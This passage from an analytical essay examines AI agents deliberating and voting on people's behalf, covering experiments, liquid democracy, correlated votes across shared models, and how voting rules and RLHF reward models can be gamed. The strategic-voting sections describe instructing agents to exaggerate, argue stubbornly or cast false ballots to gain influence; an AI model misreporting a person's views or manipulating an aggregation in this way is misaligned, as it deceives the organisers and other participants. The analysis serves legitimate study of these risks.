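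By this standard, someone who has checked that an agent's past answers match their own views can defer to it without doing so blindly, but someone who switched it on and never checked its answers lacks that basis for trust. Many Habermolt users may be in the second group, since few ever revised an opinion. The Australian viewers also learned why people like themselves had changed their minds, and could decide whether the reason convinced them. Delegation with informed trust can thus give an agent's vote some authority, but that authority comes from the person's decision to trust the agent, and the vote is still not the person's considered judgement on the question.

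### An interview before and a report afterwards

An agent could also help the person it represents reflect. Before a discussion, it could ask what they think and how they would answer someone who disagreed. Afterwards, it could report the best arguments on the other side and ask whether they wanted to change their vote before it counted. The person would then read other people's reasons, much as the people who worked alone did in the experiment by Minozzi and colleagues. This has some precedent at a larger scale. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, concludes from a review of research that well-publicised citizens' panels can influence the opinions and voting intentions of people who did not attend.

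The third premise is therefore not true of every possible agent. But a report works only if the person reads it and it contains the reasons that would have changed their mind. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that language models summarise frequent points well but tend to miss rare ones, even when those matter most. They wrote about models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The man in the earlier example might have been the only person in the discussion with his experience, and a summary that omitted him would not have changed her opinion.

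The discussion also has to contain some disagreement. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents for invented people wrote rules for groups of AI agents working together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so an agent representing a real person would have had no objections to report back for that person to consider. The researchers then had the agents divide a fixed budget instead, so that more money for one priority meant less for another.

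How well someone engages with other views may also depend on hearing about other people's lives. In *Seeing the Other Side*, Muradova (2020) uses evidence from the Irish Citizens' Assembly and a laboratory experiment to argue that deliberation makes people more reflective by leading them to imagine others' experiences and feelings. She emphasises the mix of factual argument and personal stories. An agent can pass on a story, but it is an open question whether this has the same effect as hearing it from the person who lived it.

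### The experiment with 746 people

Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, have run the largest test so far of how people respond when an agent deliberates for them. They recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. Of the 814 who finished, they excluded 68 for failing an attention check. The remaining 746 each went through three processes in random order, each time with a topic drawn at random from six, including deepfakes, privacy and the economy. In each process, participants divided a budget among four priorities. For deepfakes, these were better detection tools, public education, penalties, and a right to have content removed.

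In *direct discussion*, participants spoke for themselves in a group with four AI agents playing invented people. In the *agent* process, an agent interviewed them and took their place in a similar group. The *single AI* process had no discussion. The Policy Writer, the AI that drafted the budget in the other two processes, interviewed the participant, received four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget on its own.

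On a ten-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper's headline figures are that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. Those percentages do not come from the ten-point scale, on which 6.9 is only about halfway between 6.1 and 7.6. Anthis and colleagues measured satisfaction in three ways, and the effects they report imply a different percentage for each:

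| Measure | Direct discussion over single AI | Agent over single AI | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.38 | 0.26 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, final comparison on a ten-point scale | 0.57 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during each process | 0.20 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.30 | 0.25 | 82% |

The effects are in standardised units. The 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction figures, and participants were least impressed with the agent during the process. The remaining difference in fairness between the agent and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

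Participants also stated their own preferred budget before and after each process. It changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agent process, a small but statistically significant difference. The change after the agent process was about 90% as large, but this is weaker evidence that people can reflect through an agent than it first appears, because some of the change could be inconsistency. People rarely divide 100% in exactly the same way twice, and any difference, in either direction, adds to the average. The experiment had no group that simply stated its budget twice, so it is unclear how much of the 13.9 points is inconsistency.

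The participants also seem to have followed their agents' discussions closely. They rated their satisfaction during the process, and one complained that their agent "was steamrolled". In everyday use, people would send an agent because they did not want to follow the discussion, so they would probably change their minds less.

A more basic limitation is that all the other discussants were AI agents in every condition. In "direct discussion", a person talked to software, and no participant heard another participant's reasons. The study therefore compares two ways of dealing with AI agents and cannot show what people lose when an agent takes their place in a discussion with other people. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare the agent process with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but the participants had not tried the human version.

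Satisfaction also does not measure legitimacy. People can enjoy a process that ignored their arguments, or resent a fair one that went against them. Legitimacy also depends on whether people who didn't take part have a reason to accept the result, and nobody asked them. Lazar and Manuali, writing about earlier experiments, say that almost any method of deliberation would look attractive when participants calmly discuss questions that don't directly concern them. The same caution applies to an experiment with an imaginary budget.

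Participants were less satisfied with the agent than with direct discussion, and how accurately they thought it had represented them explained almost none of the gap. This bears on the argument from reflection, because they evidently missed something other than accuracy. One wrote of having "no agency in the discussion", and others wanted human involvement beyond the beginning. These responses fit Lazar and Manuali's claim that taking part has a value of its own, though participants may simply have found talking more interesting than watching. Anthis and colleagues themselves list as a risk that no human is present who could reconsider their beliefs, and they recommend using agents to extend people's input, not to replace it. They also found in simulations that the instructions people give their agents can shift the outcome.

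### How much people want to delegate

In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they felt about delegation before they had tried it. Only 26.6% would be comfortable with an AI representing their arguments, and 9.5% with sending one to a meeting in their place. Asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, 8.4% chose a human who decides for them, and 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them.

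The 3.7% comes from a question about decisions that asked for respondents' first choice, so someone who chose another option might still accept an AI that decides. For the other two figures on delegation, respondents could say they were comfortable with several roles for AI. The drop from 26.6% to 9.5% is more informative, because it suggests that many people who would let an AI present their case still want to take part themselves.

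In every demographic group that CIP measured, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because humans, unlike the AI, live with the consequences. This is not quite the argument from reflection, because it concerns who has a stake and would apply even if the person an agent represents had thought the question through. Hidalgo meant his digital twins to help people who lack time. But 48.7% of these respondents said that one of the main obstacles was that their view would not change anything, and an agent cannot make an organiser act on what people say.

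*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) likewise favours AI that helps citizens express their own views and understand one another's over AI that speaks on their behalf. The paper treats meeting in person as the gold standard but argues that well-designed online discussion can produce comparable results with far more people.

CIP's respondents may, however, be unusually open to AI. They came from Prolific, and 67% were under 35. In several areas of local government, more of them wanted AI assistance than human assistance. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) reports a representative survey in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI did the work of human facilitators and moderators, and expected its quality to be lower. Their willingness also depended on their attitudes to AI. Using agents might have a similar effect on who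 is willing to take part. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who used AI more and liked it better were more satisfied with all three processes. A consultation that relied on agents could therefore attract AI's supporters and put off its critics, which would be a particular problem when the subject is how AI should behave.

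## Delegated votes and the loss of independence

Agents that can't deliberate for people can still vote for them, and a count of faithful votes may be a good record of what people want. But counting 1,000 votes as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence may greatly overstate how much they show if the agents run on the same model, even when each agent votes for a different real person. Researchers have long studied a similar problem in delegated voting, which arises when many people give their votes to the same person.

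### From proxy voting to liquid democracy

In *proxy voting*, people can vote themselves or authorise someone else to vote for them. *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process* (Miller, 1969) proposed this for legislation. *Direct Voting and Proxy Voting* (Green-Armytage, 2014) recounts that Miller imagined a computer console in every home. Citizens could vote on every issue, leave every issue to a proxy or do some of each, and could change their proxy at will. The economist Martin Shubik replied in 1970 that politics might then move too fast for people to think, and suggested holding every referendum twice, at least six weeks apart.

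*Liquid democracy* also lets proxies pass on the votes they hold. If Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Carla, Carla's vote counts three times, and Ana can take hers back at any time. Green-Armytage argues that delegation helps people who lack time to study an issue, because a better-informed person with similar values may express those values more accurately than they could. In his version, voters copy their proxy's choice onto their own ballots and cast them themselves, but a proxy whom 10,000 people copy still decides 10,000 ballots.

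### The jury theorem

The classic mathematical argument for asking many people is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which dates from 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of n voters (an odd number) picks the right one with probability p. If they vote independently, the chance that the majority is right is:

P(majority right) = sum over all k greater than n/2 of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

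Here k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If p is above one half, this chance rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. For 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time, it is about 99.9%.

Independence here means that one voter's mistake makes another voter's mistake neither more nor less likely. This no longer holds if the 1,001 people are replaced by 1,001 agents that copy one model with 70% accuracy. The agents are all right or all wrong together, so their majority is right only 70% of the time. That makes the group less accurate than the original one, even though each agent is more accurate than the person it replaced.

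The copies don't need to form a majority to have this effect. Suppose 150 voters copy the model and the other 851 vote independently as before. When the model is wrong, the right answer gets about 468 votes from the others and almost never reaches the 501 it needs. The group is again right only about 70% of the time. Even 91 copies would reduce its accuracy to about 85%.

### When delegation makes a group less accurate

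Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, asked whether any way of delegating votes reliably beats direct voting on a question with a right answer. They assumed that people delegate only to acquaintances who are more likely to be right than they are, which favours delegation.

Delegation can make a group less accurate even when people delegate to someone more accurate than they are. In one example, everyone knows the same person, who is right 80% of the time, while the others are each right two-thirds of the time. A large group is almost certain to be right if everyone votes directly, but if they all delegate to that person, the group is right only 80% of the time, whatever its size.

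Their main theorem concerns *local* rules, under which people decide whether to delegate by looking only at their own acquaintances. A good rule should have *positive gain*, which means it improves accuracy by a fixed amount in at least some large groups. It should also *do no harm*, which means any loss of accuracy shrinks to zero as groups grow. Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule has both properties, because voters cannot see how many others are delegating to the same few people. If three well-known people who are each right 80% of the time collect most of the votes, all three will be wrong 0.8% of the time, and adding voters does not reduce that risk. A central authority can avoid the problem by capping how many votes one person may hold.

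Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, reached a more favourable result by changing the assumptions. In their model, anyone can delegate to anyone, and people's abilities are drawn at random from the same distribution. They studied three patterns of delegation, including one in which less able voters are more likely to delegate but choose their delegate at random, and another in which more able people attract somewhat more votes. Under these two patterns, the most votes one person is likely to collect grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters, so going from a thousand voters to a million only doubles the limit. No one collects enough votes to dominate, and those who end up voting are more accurate on average. Delegation then has both properties that Kahng and colleagues wanted.

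Both models assume that the remaining voters make independent mistakes. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* by adding a public event, such as a misleading report, after people have delegated but before the vote. They showed that choosing delegates by their average accuracy can then do harm.

Suppose that ordinary voters are right 60% of the time, whether or not a misleading report appears before the vote. Delegates are right 90% of the time without the report and 40% of the time with it. If the report appears before half of all votes, delegates average 65% and look like the better choice. But a large group voting directly almost always reaches the right decision, while a large group of delegates almost always reaches the wrong one when the report appears. For AI agents, a model update could have the same effect as the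 report. It would change all the agents at once, and people who had checked their agents' past answers would have checked only the old model.

### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

The largest real test of liquid democracy took place in Germany's Pirate Party, which adopted the LiquidFeedback platform in 2010. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's complete records from August 2010 to November 2013. Its 13,836 users made 14,964 delegations. Most users received no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. One of these "super-voters", a linguistics professor, received so many that his "vote was like a decree", according to *Der Spiegel* (quoted by Kahng and colleagues).

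Kling and colleagues found that the super-voters often voted with the majority and did not fully use their power to change results. But their voting did not closely match that of the people they represented. Before delegating, users had voted the same way as their future delegate 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two random users.

The super-voters behaved well, but that does not settle whether anyone should hold so much power. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) argues for a balanced distribution of power without assuming that votes have a right answer, so its argument also applies to questions about values. By contrast, *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* (2025) argues that passing votes along a chain can help regulate influence.

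The party's members could at least see the problem, because votes and delegations were on record. People argued about the super-voters, and anyone who objected could take their vote back. Many users stopped using the platform after that argument.

### Separate agents on a shared model

When the proxies are agents, each person has their own, and each agent casts one vote. An agent that has too little information about its person usually falls back on the model's default view. If thousands of agents do this on the same question, the model in effect holds thousands of votes, even though nobody has transferred a vote and a record of delegations would show perfect equality.

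Running many people's agents on the same model removes the protection that Halpern and colleagues found, which depends on the largest delegate's share of the votes shrinking as the electorate grows. A model that determines 15% of the votes among a thousand people will probably determine about 15% among a million. A cap on votes per delegate would not help either, because no agent has more than one vote.

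*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers who model mixed groups of people and machines typically assume that the machines are independent, although agents owned by the same company might act together. Agents that run on the same model can lose their independence even if nobody coordinates them.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much information this costs. If every answer has the same variance σ² and every pair of answers has the same correlation ρ, the average of n answers has this variance:

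variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

An average of independent answers has a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 answers and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. An organiser who assumed the answers were independent would report a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on an evenly split question, when the real margin was about 22.

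| Number of answers | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |

The effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers, so recruiting more people soon stops helping. Correlation here is different from agreement. If 90% of the public support a rule, two people chosen at random will usually agree about it, but their answers are still independent because neither person affects the other and no common source affects both.

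Only 224 of 1,000 participants need to copy the same chatbot to produce an average correlation of 0.05. Suppose the other 776 answer independently, and every answer, including the chatbot's, is equally likely to be yes or no. Two participants chosen at random are both copiers about 5% of the time. Copiers' answers always match and all other pairs are uncorrelated, so the average correlation is 0.05. If 300 participants copied the chatbot, the effective sample size would fall to about 11.

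This shared error is easier to trace than ordinary bias if the organiser knows which model the agents use. The organiser can find the model's default answer by asking it the same question without asking it to represent anyone. If the agents' votes lean towards that answer more than the votes of a verified sample of people do, the model's default probably explains the difference.

### What independence adds when there is no right answer

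Accuracy is a useful standard for a question such as whether a chatbot gives wrong drug doses more often than a pharmacist. It is less useful for deciding whether a chatbot should tell a dying patient their prognosis without being asked. People can know all the facts and still disagree, and there is no answer key for scoring their votes. The jury theorem therefore can't show that the majority is right about such a question.

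People can still make mistakes in expressing what they value. Green-Armytage separates a voter's true position on an issue from the error in turning that position into a vote. This error is larger when the voter knows less about the issue. For example, someone may be sure that patients should decide what they are told, but misjudge which of two draft rules would achieve that. If voters' errors share a source, they no longer cancel out and can shift the overall result.

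Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe how this could happen with agents. In their mathematical model, the position an agent expresses is, on average, a mixture of its person's view and the AI's starting assumption about people in general:

expected position = λ × person's view + (1 − λ) × AI's starting assumption

The weight λ on a person's own view runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the person reveals more. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10 for how cautious a chatbot should be, the AI might start from 7. If two people hold views of 2 and 6, and each reveals enough for a weight of 0.6, their agents will express positions of 4.0 and 6.4 on average. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and their average rises from 4 to 5.2. Adding more participants would not correct the average, because every new agent's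 position would also be pulled toward 7.

The equation is an assumption, but it fits what happened on Habermolt, where opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview.

When agents' votes aren't independent, a developer can mistake its model's default for common ground among the public. This is a serious problem for a process that looks for agreement between opposing groups, as Anthropic's did in 2023. In the earlier example, a statement had 95% agreement in one group and 40% in the other, for a group-aware consensus of 0.38. If 60% of the agents in each group lacked enough information and voted yes by default, while the rest voted as their people would, measured agreement would rise to 98% and 76%, and the score to 0.74. The cutoff for Anthropic's experimental constitution was 0.723, so the statement would have been included although most of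 the second group opposed it.

### AI shareholder representatives

Shareholder votes would be a practical place to test personal agents. Mutual funds hold shares for small investors, and fund managers usually decide how to vote them. Some large managers now let investors choose among several voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible joined a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative instead. The representative would learn from the investor's answers to questions about their background and views, vote on every proposal, explain its votes and accept corrections.

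The fund would then add up the estimated support for a proposal:

support = sum over all investors of vᵢ × π(xᵢ, p)

Here vᵢ is the investor's share of the fund, xᵢ is what the system knows about them, p is the proposal, and π is the model that estimates the probability that they would support it. In the simpler of two designs, π is the same for everyone and only xᵢ differs. The other design trains the model further on data about individuals' preferences, which may make it more accurate but could make it work less well on unfamiliar subjects.

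Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to use these probabilities as they are or round each one to a yes or a no, but the choice can be decisive when agents share a model. Suppose the model has little information about 10,000 investors with equal holdings and gives each a 55% chance of supporting a proposal. Averaging the probabilities gives 55% support. Rounding first gives 100%, because the model's slight lean toward yes becomes a yes vote for every investor.

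In their proposal, Fulay and colleagues warn about "algorithmic convergence" of this kind and compare it to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated traders following one another made market swings worse. They have not yet tested their system. They want researchers to begin by studying shareholders' preferences through voting records, interviews and controlled studies, and they suggest checking the system's predictions against investors' own votes on existing proposals.

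### Artificial delegates for absent voters

Most small investors never vote, which gives activist investors and advisory firms more influence. An *artificial delegate* would vote on behalf of people who don't vote themselves, so that a small, motivated group no longer decides for everyone. If the person has authorised it, it is a delegated agent like any other. Otherwise, its vote is only a forecast of what the person would have chosen, and an organiser should not count it as participation.

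Whether such delegates improve the result depends on how often they fall back on a default. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 people vote on a rule, and 55% of them support it, compared with 45% of the other 8,000. The rule passes with 55% in favour, but it would fail with 47% if everyone voted.

If AI delegates voted exactly as the absent people would have, the rule would fail, as it should. But if 30% of the delegates have too little information and vote yes by default, support rises to about 60%, further from the true figure than the low-turnout result. In this example, the delegates improve the estimate only if fewer than about 18% vote by default, and they reverse the wrong decision only if fewer than about 7% do.

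That may be hard, because people who don't vote are probably also the least likely to spend time briefing an agent. An organiser could publish the direct and delegated votes separately, so that anyone can see whether the delegates changed the result.

### Whether mixing models restores diversity

An organiser could try to reduce this shared influence by spreading participants' agents across models from several companies. Tests on questions with known answers suggest this would help less than one might expect.

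In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli also estimated the independence of panels of people on this and two similar tests by drawing ten answers per question from the pooled human answers. These panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, though the method treats people as interchangeable.

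Using models from different companies made little difference. Models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than those from different companies, and the most correlated pair was one model from Anthropic and one from Google. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the seven that remained were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder set of tests, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Chen also tested 67 models on mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the rate expected from their pairwise correlations. That figure rests on only 17 problems,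 but it shows that the effective-sample formula, which uses average correlation, can miss cases where every model fails together.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they made more similar errors.

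All of these studies used questions with an accepted answer, and models might differ more on values. Habermolt's results give little reason to expect this, because opinions from agents hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were as similar to one another as those from its own agents.

Mixing models can also make a participant's influence depend partly on which model represents them. In simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues assigned each agent one of five models at random. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 were the most successful at bringing the group's budget close to the wishes of the people they represented, and those running on Mistral Large were the least successful. The differences were smaller when all five models came from Google's Gemini family.

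Reducing how often agents need a default may help more than varying the default. In the earlier example, 224 of the 1,000 answers copy one model, and the effective sample is about 20. Dividing the copiers evenly among five models whose answers correlate with one another at 0.39 would raise it to about 38. Keeping a single model but halving the number of copiers to 112, for example by having agents first interview the people they represent on the topic, would raise it to about 74.

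## Strategic instructions: gaining influence through one's own agent

A participant with only one agent, which is declared and knows her views well, may still want more than an equal say. She might tell it to pull the result as far towards her views as it can. Whether she succeeds depends on how the organiser turns answers into a result.

### Why almost every voting rule can reward a false ballot

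A decision rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting their view. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a rule cannot be strategyproof if it picks one winner without using chance, at least three options can win, and no single voter always decides (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, 2026). Under any such rule, there is at least one combination of opinions in which somebody gets a better result by voting insincerely.

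The *Borda count*, which gives points for each place in a ranking, is easy to exploit. Suppose five people rank four chatbot responses, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. Three people rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. Response A wins by 13 points to 12. But if one of B's two supporters submits B, C, D, A instead, ranking A last only because it is B's main rival and still thinking it second best, A falls to 11 points and B wins.

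The theorem does not show how often such opportunities arise or whether a voter could find them. For a long time, organisers took some comfort from this.

### The barriers of computation and information

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proposed that a voting rule open to manipulation in principle could still be protected if working out which false ballot to cast took too long. Researchers later showed that this problem is NP-complete for many rules, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Even a lone manipulator faces an NP-complete problem under *single transferable vote*, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest candidate and passes on that candidate's votes.

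Computational complexity was already a weak barrier to manipulation before AI agents existed. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, pointed out that proofs of hardness concern only the worst case. His experiments found single transferable vote easy to manipulate in practice, according to *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017). *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that under any reasonable rule with three options, even a random false ballot from a random voter has a non-negligible probability of getting that voter a better result. Consultation questions also tend to have few options. Four responses can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an agent can try them all.

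The other barrier was lack of information. *Detecting Possible Manipulators in Elections* (2014) notes that the classical problem assumes manipulators know how everyone else will vote. A person filling in a survey at home doesn't know this, but an agent often has more information. On Habermolt, for example, agents read one another's opinions before they rank the proposed statements.

Partial information about the other votes can be enough to manipulate an election. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues describe a study in which Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate small elections with limited information about the other votes. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count more easily than instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of single transferable vote. An organiser can therefore make manipulation harder by choosing a different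 voting rule.

Language models do not seem to vote strategically by default, though the evidence is indirect. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game where an adviser gains from misleading a listener. The strategic approach is to reveal only a range that contains the truth. By default, the models instead reported the truth plus a constant bias, which a listener could easily subtract. The reasoning models could work out what ranges to report when the researchers told them how many to use. However, honesty was usually the more profitable choice in this game, so the result does not show what models would do when deception is more profitable. A participant who tells her agent to be strategic does not depend on its defaults anyway. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a test of 600 small elections to measure how often models find a false ballot that benefits the voter,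 but have not yet reported results for any language model.

### Averages and medians

Some rules leave people less to gain from giving their agents strategic instructions. Suppose five people decide what share of a safety budget should go to one priority. Four want 20% and the fifth wants 40%.

| Rule | The fifth person honestly says 40% | The fifth person claims 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 24% | 36% |
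| Median | 20% | 20% |

If the answers are averaged, the exaggeration brings the result much closer to the 40% the fifth person wants. The other four can retaliate by claiming 0%, which brings the average back to 20%. That result is reasonable, but the organiser's records now show four people who want to spend nothing and one who wants to spend everything, although nobody holds either view.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order. The economist Hervé Moulin set out when rules of this kind are strategyproof in *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980). The answers must lie on a single line, and each person must like a result less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. Someone whose ideal is above the median gains nothing by claiming more, because their answer is already above it. They can move the median only by giving an answer below it,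 which takes the result further from what they want. The drawback is that the median ignores how far away the other answers are, so the result in the example is 20% whether the fifth person wants 21% or 100%.

The protection can fail when a budget has several parts. Suppose three people are dividing money among three priorities. Two of them want 60/20/20 and 20/20/60, and the third wants 50/40/10. The medians are 50/20/20, which add up to 90%, so the organiser scales them to about 56/22/22. If the third person claims to want 40/50/10, the medians become 40/20/20, and scaling gives 50/25/25. The total gap between the result and what that person really wants falls from about 36 percentage points to 30.

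Deciding separate questions separately is safer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that voting issue by issue is strategyproof if more support for an option never hurts it and people's preferences add up across issues. Anthropic's 2023 consultation took votes on single statements but did not decide each one separately, because statements competed for a limited number of places and the opinion groups depended on how people voted. One vote changed the rate of agreement in the smaller group about 1.8 times as much as in the larger group. A participant could therefore have gained influence by voting on other statements in a way that put them in the smaller group. An agent with access to the other participants' votes could work out how to do this by simulating the grouping.

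Free text is harder still, because there is no median of five paragraphs about how a chatbot should discuss suicide. Agents can rank candidate statements, as they do on Habermolt, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again if there are three or more statements. Alternatively, a language model can read the arguments and write the result. Researchers then have no fixed rule to analyse, so they have to find out by experiment how a participant could gain influence.

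### Influence in discussions between agents

Anthis and colleagues ran such an experiment, with 5,947 simulated discussions about AI safety budgets. In each, five agents represented five invented people, and an AI Policy Writer redrafted the budget after every round. They measured a person's influence as the similarity between that person's preferred budget and the final one, from 0 for no overlap to 100 for a perfect match. For example, someone who wanted a 60/20/10/10 split and got 40/30/20/10 would score 80.

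The researchers randomly varied six things for each agent: the length of its messages, how cooperative it was, how analytically it argued, whether it stated its person's preferences as numbers, when it spoke and which model it ran on. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, were less cooperative, stated preferences as numbers or spoke later in each round. The choice of model also affected influence, but an analytical style did not.

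A second experiment found the same pattern in 6,000 discussions where all the agents ran on Gemini models. The table shows the size of each effect in this second experiment. The figures for message length, cooperativeness and analytical style apply the average effect to the whole range tested.

| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | +3.4 |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | +3.1 |
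| Accurate numbers instead of none | +2.5 |
| Exaggerated numbers instead of none | +2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | +1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | +1.3 |
| Most analytical style instead of least | No significant effect |

For comparison, the final budget of a group that included a person's agent was 6.2 points closer to that person's wishes than the budgets of other groups on the same topic. Telling an agent to write 100 words instead of 5 therefore had more than half the effect of having an agent in the discussion at all. A participant whose agent is long-winded and stubborn but accurate meets the sincerity condition and still gets more than an equal say.

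Exaggeration worked less well than it does under averaging. Accurate numbers gave significantly more influence than exaggerated ones in the main experiment, and the two did about equally well in the Gemini experiment. But the exaggerating agents were at a disadvantage, so this does not show that honesty is the best strategy. They had to wait for the first draft before making inflated demands, such as asking for 100% for a priority when their person wanted 60% and the draft gave it 40%. Agents with accurate numbers could argue for them from the start. All the agents also had instructions not to lie about what their person had said, which may have weakened the inflated demands.

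The people in these discussions were simulated, and a single model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote all the budgets. A different Policy Writer might respond less to length or stubbornness. The experiments also measured an agent's gains when the other agents' instructions varied at random. If every participant asked for a long-winded and stubborn agent, the advantages would probably cancel out and the discussion would be worse. There is some pressure toward stubborn agents, since people in the 746-person experiment who had less cooperative agents were more in favor of being represented by an agent.

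Anthis and colleagues suggest *speaking budgets* as a remedy. Each agent could, for example, speak up to ten times, whenever it chose. They have not tested the idea, and their results suggest that it would leave most of the problem unsolved. The agents already sent one message each per round, so the advantage of long messages came from their length, which would have to be addressed by limiting words rather than turns. Letting agents choose when to speak could make matters worse, because speaking late helps and agents would have a reason to save their turns for the end. Randomising the order in every round would be better. The organiser could also remove the advantage of giving numbers by asking every participant for them on a standard form. None of these measures would deal with stubbornness, which an organiser can hardly forbid without also penalising people who hold firm views.

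### How much to tell an agent

People can also act strategically in deciding how much to tell their agents. Chen and colleagues, whose model treats an agent's position as a mixture of its person's view and the AI's starting assumption, analyse this as a game between two people. Each chooses how much to reveal, and the decision is the average of their agents' positions. Each person wants to minimise:

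loss = (own ideal − decision)² + cost of revealing

The cost covers the time and effort of informing the agent. It rises ever more steeply, so nobody reveals everything.

How much people reveal depends on whether their views lie on the same side of the AI's starting assumption. Suppose the AI starts from 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, two people with ideals of 2 and 8 each reveal enough for their own view to get a weight of 89%, because each is trying to stop the other from pulling the decision away. The decision is 5, the same as if they had spoken for themselves. Two people who both want 8 reveal less, because each benefits from what the other tells their agent. Their views get a weight of only 67%, and the decision is 7 instead of 8.

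Someone whose view is close to the AI's starting point can gain influence without effort. Suppose one person wants 8 and the other wants 5.5. If they spoke for themselves, the decision would be 6.75. With agents, the second person reveals nothing, the first reveals a good deal but not everything, and the decision is about 6.2. People who happen to agree with a model's defaults would have this advantage on every question.

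The model has only two people and assumes they are honest. If they could lie, the pair who both want 8 could correct the result by each claiming 9.5. An organiser who saw those claims could not tell whether people were trying to gain extra influence or compensating for agents that understated their views.

### When rankings train the model directly

A developer can also use people's answers as training data without holding a vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how this works in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rank a model's outputs, and the developer uses the rankings to build a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate any output. The developer then trains the original model further, making it more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

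This procedure implicitly applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to many people's pooled comparisons orders responses as a Borda count would, given unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. A response's position depends on how often it wins against all the others. In the earlier example, response A wins 13 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 12. If one of B's supporters pretends that A is worse than C and D, which that person doesn't even like, A wins only 11 and the reward model gives B the higher score.

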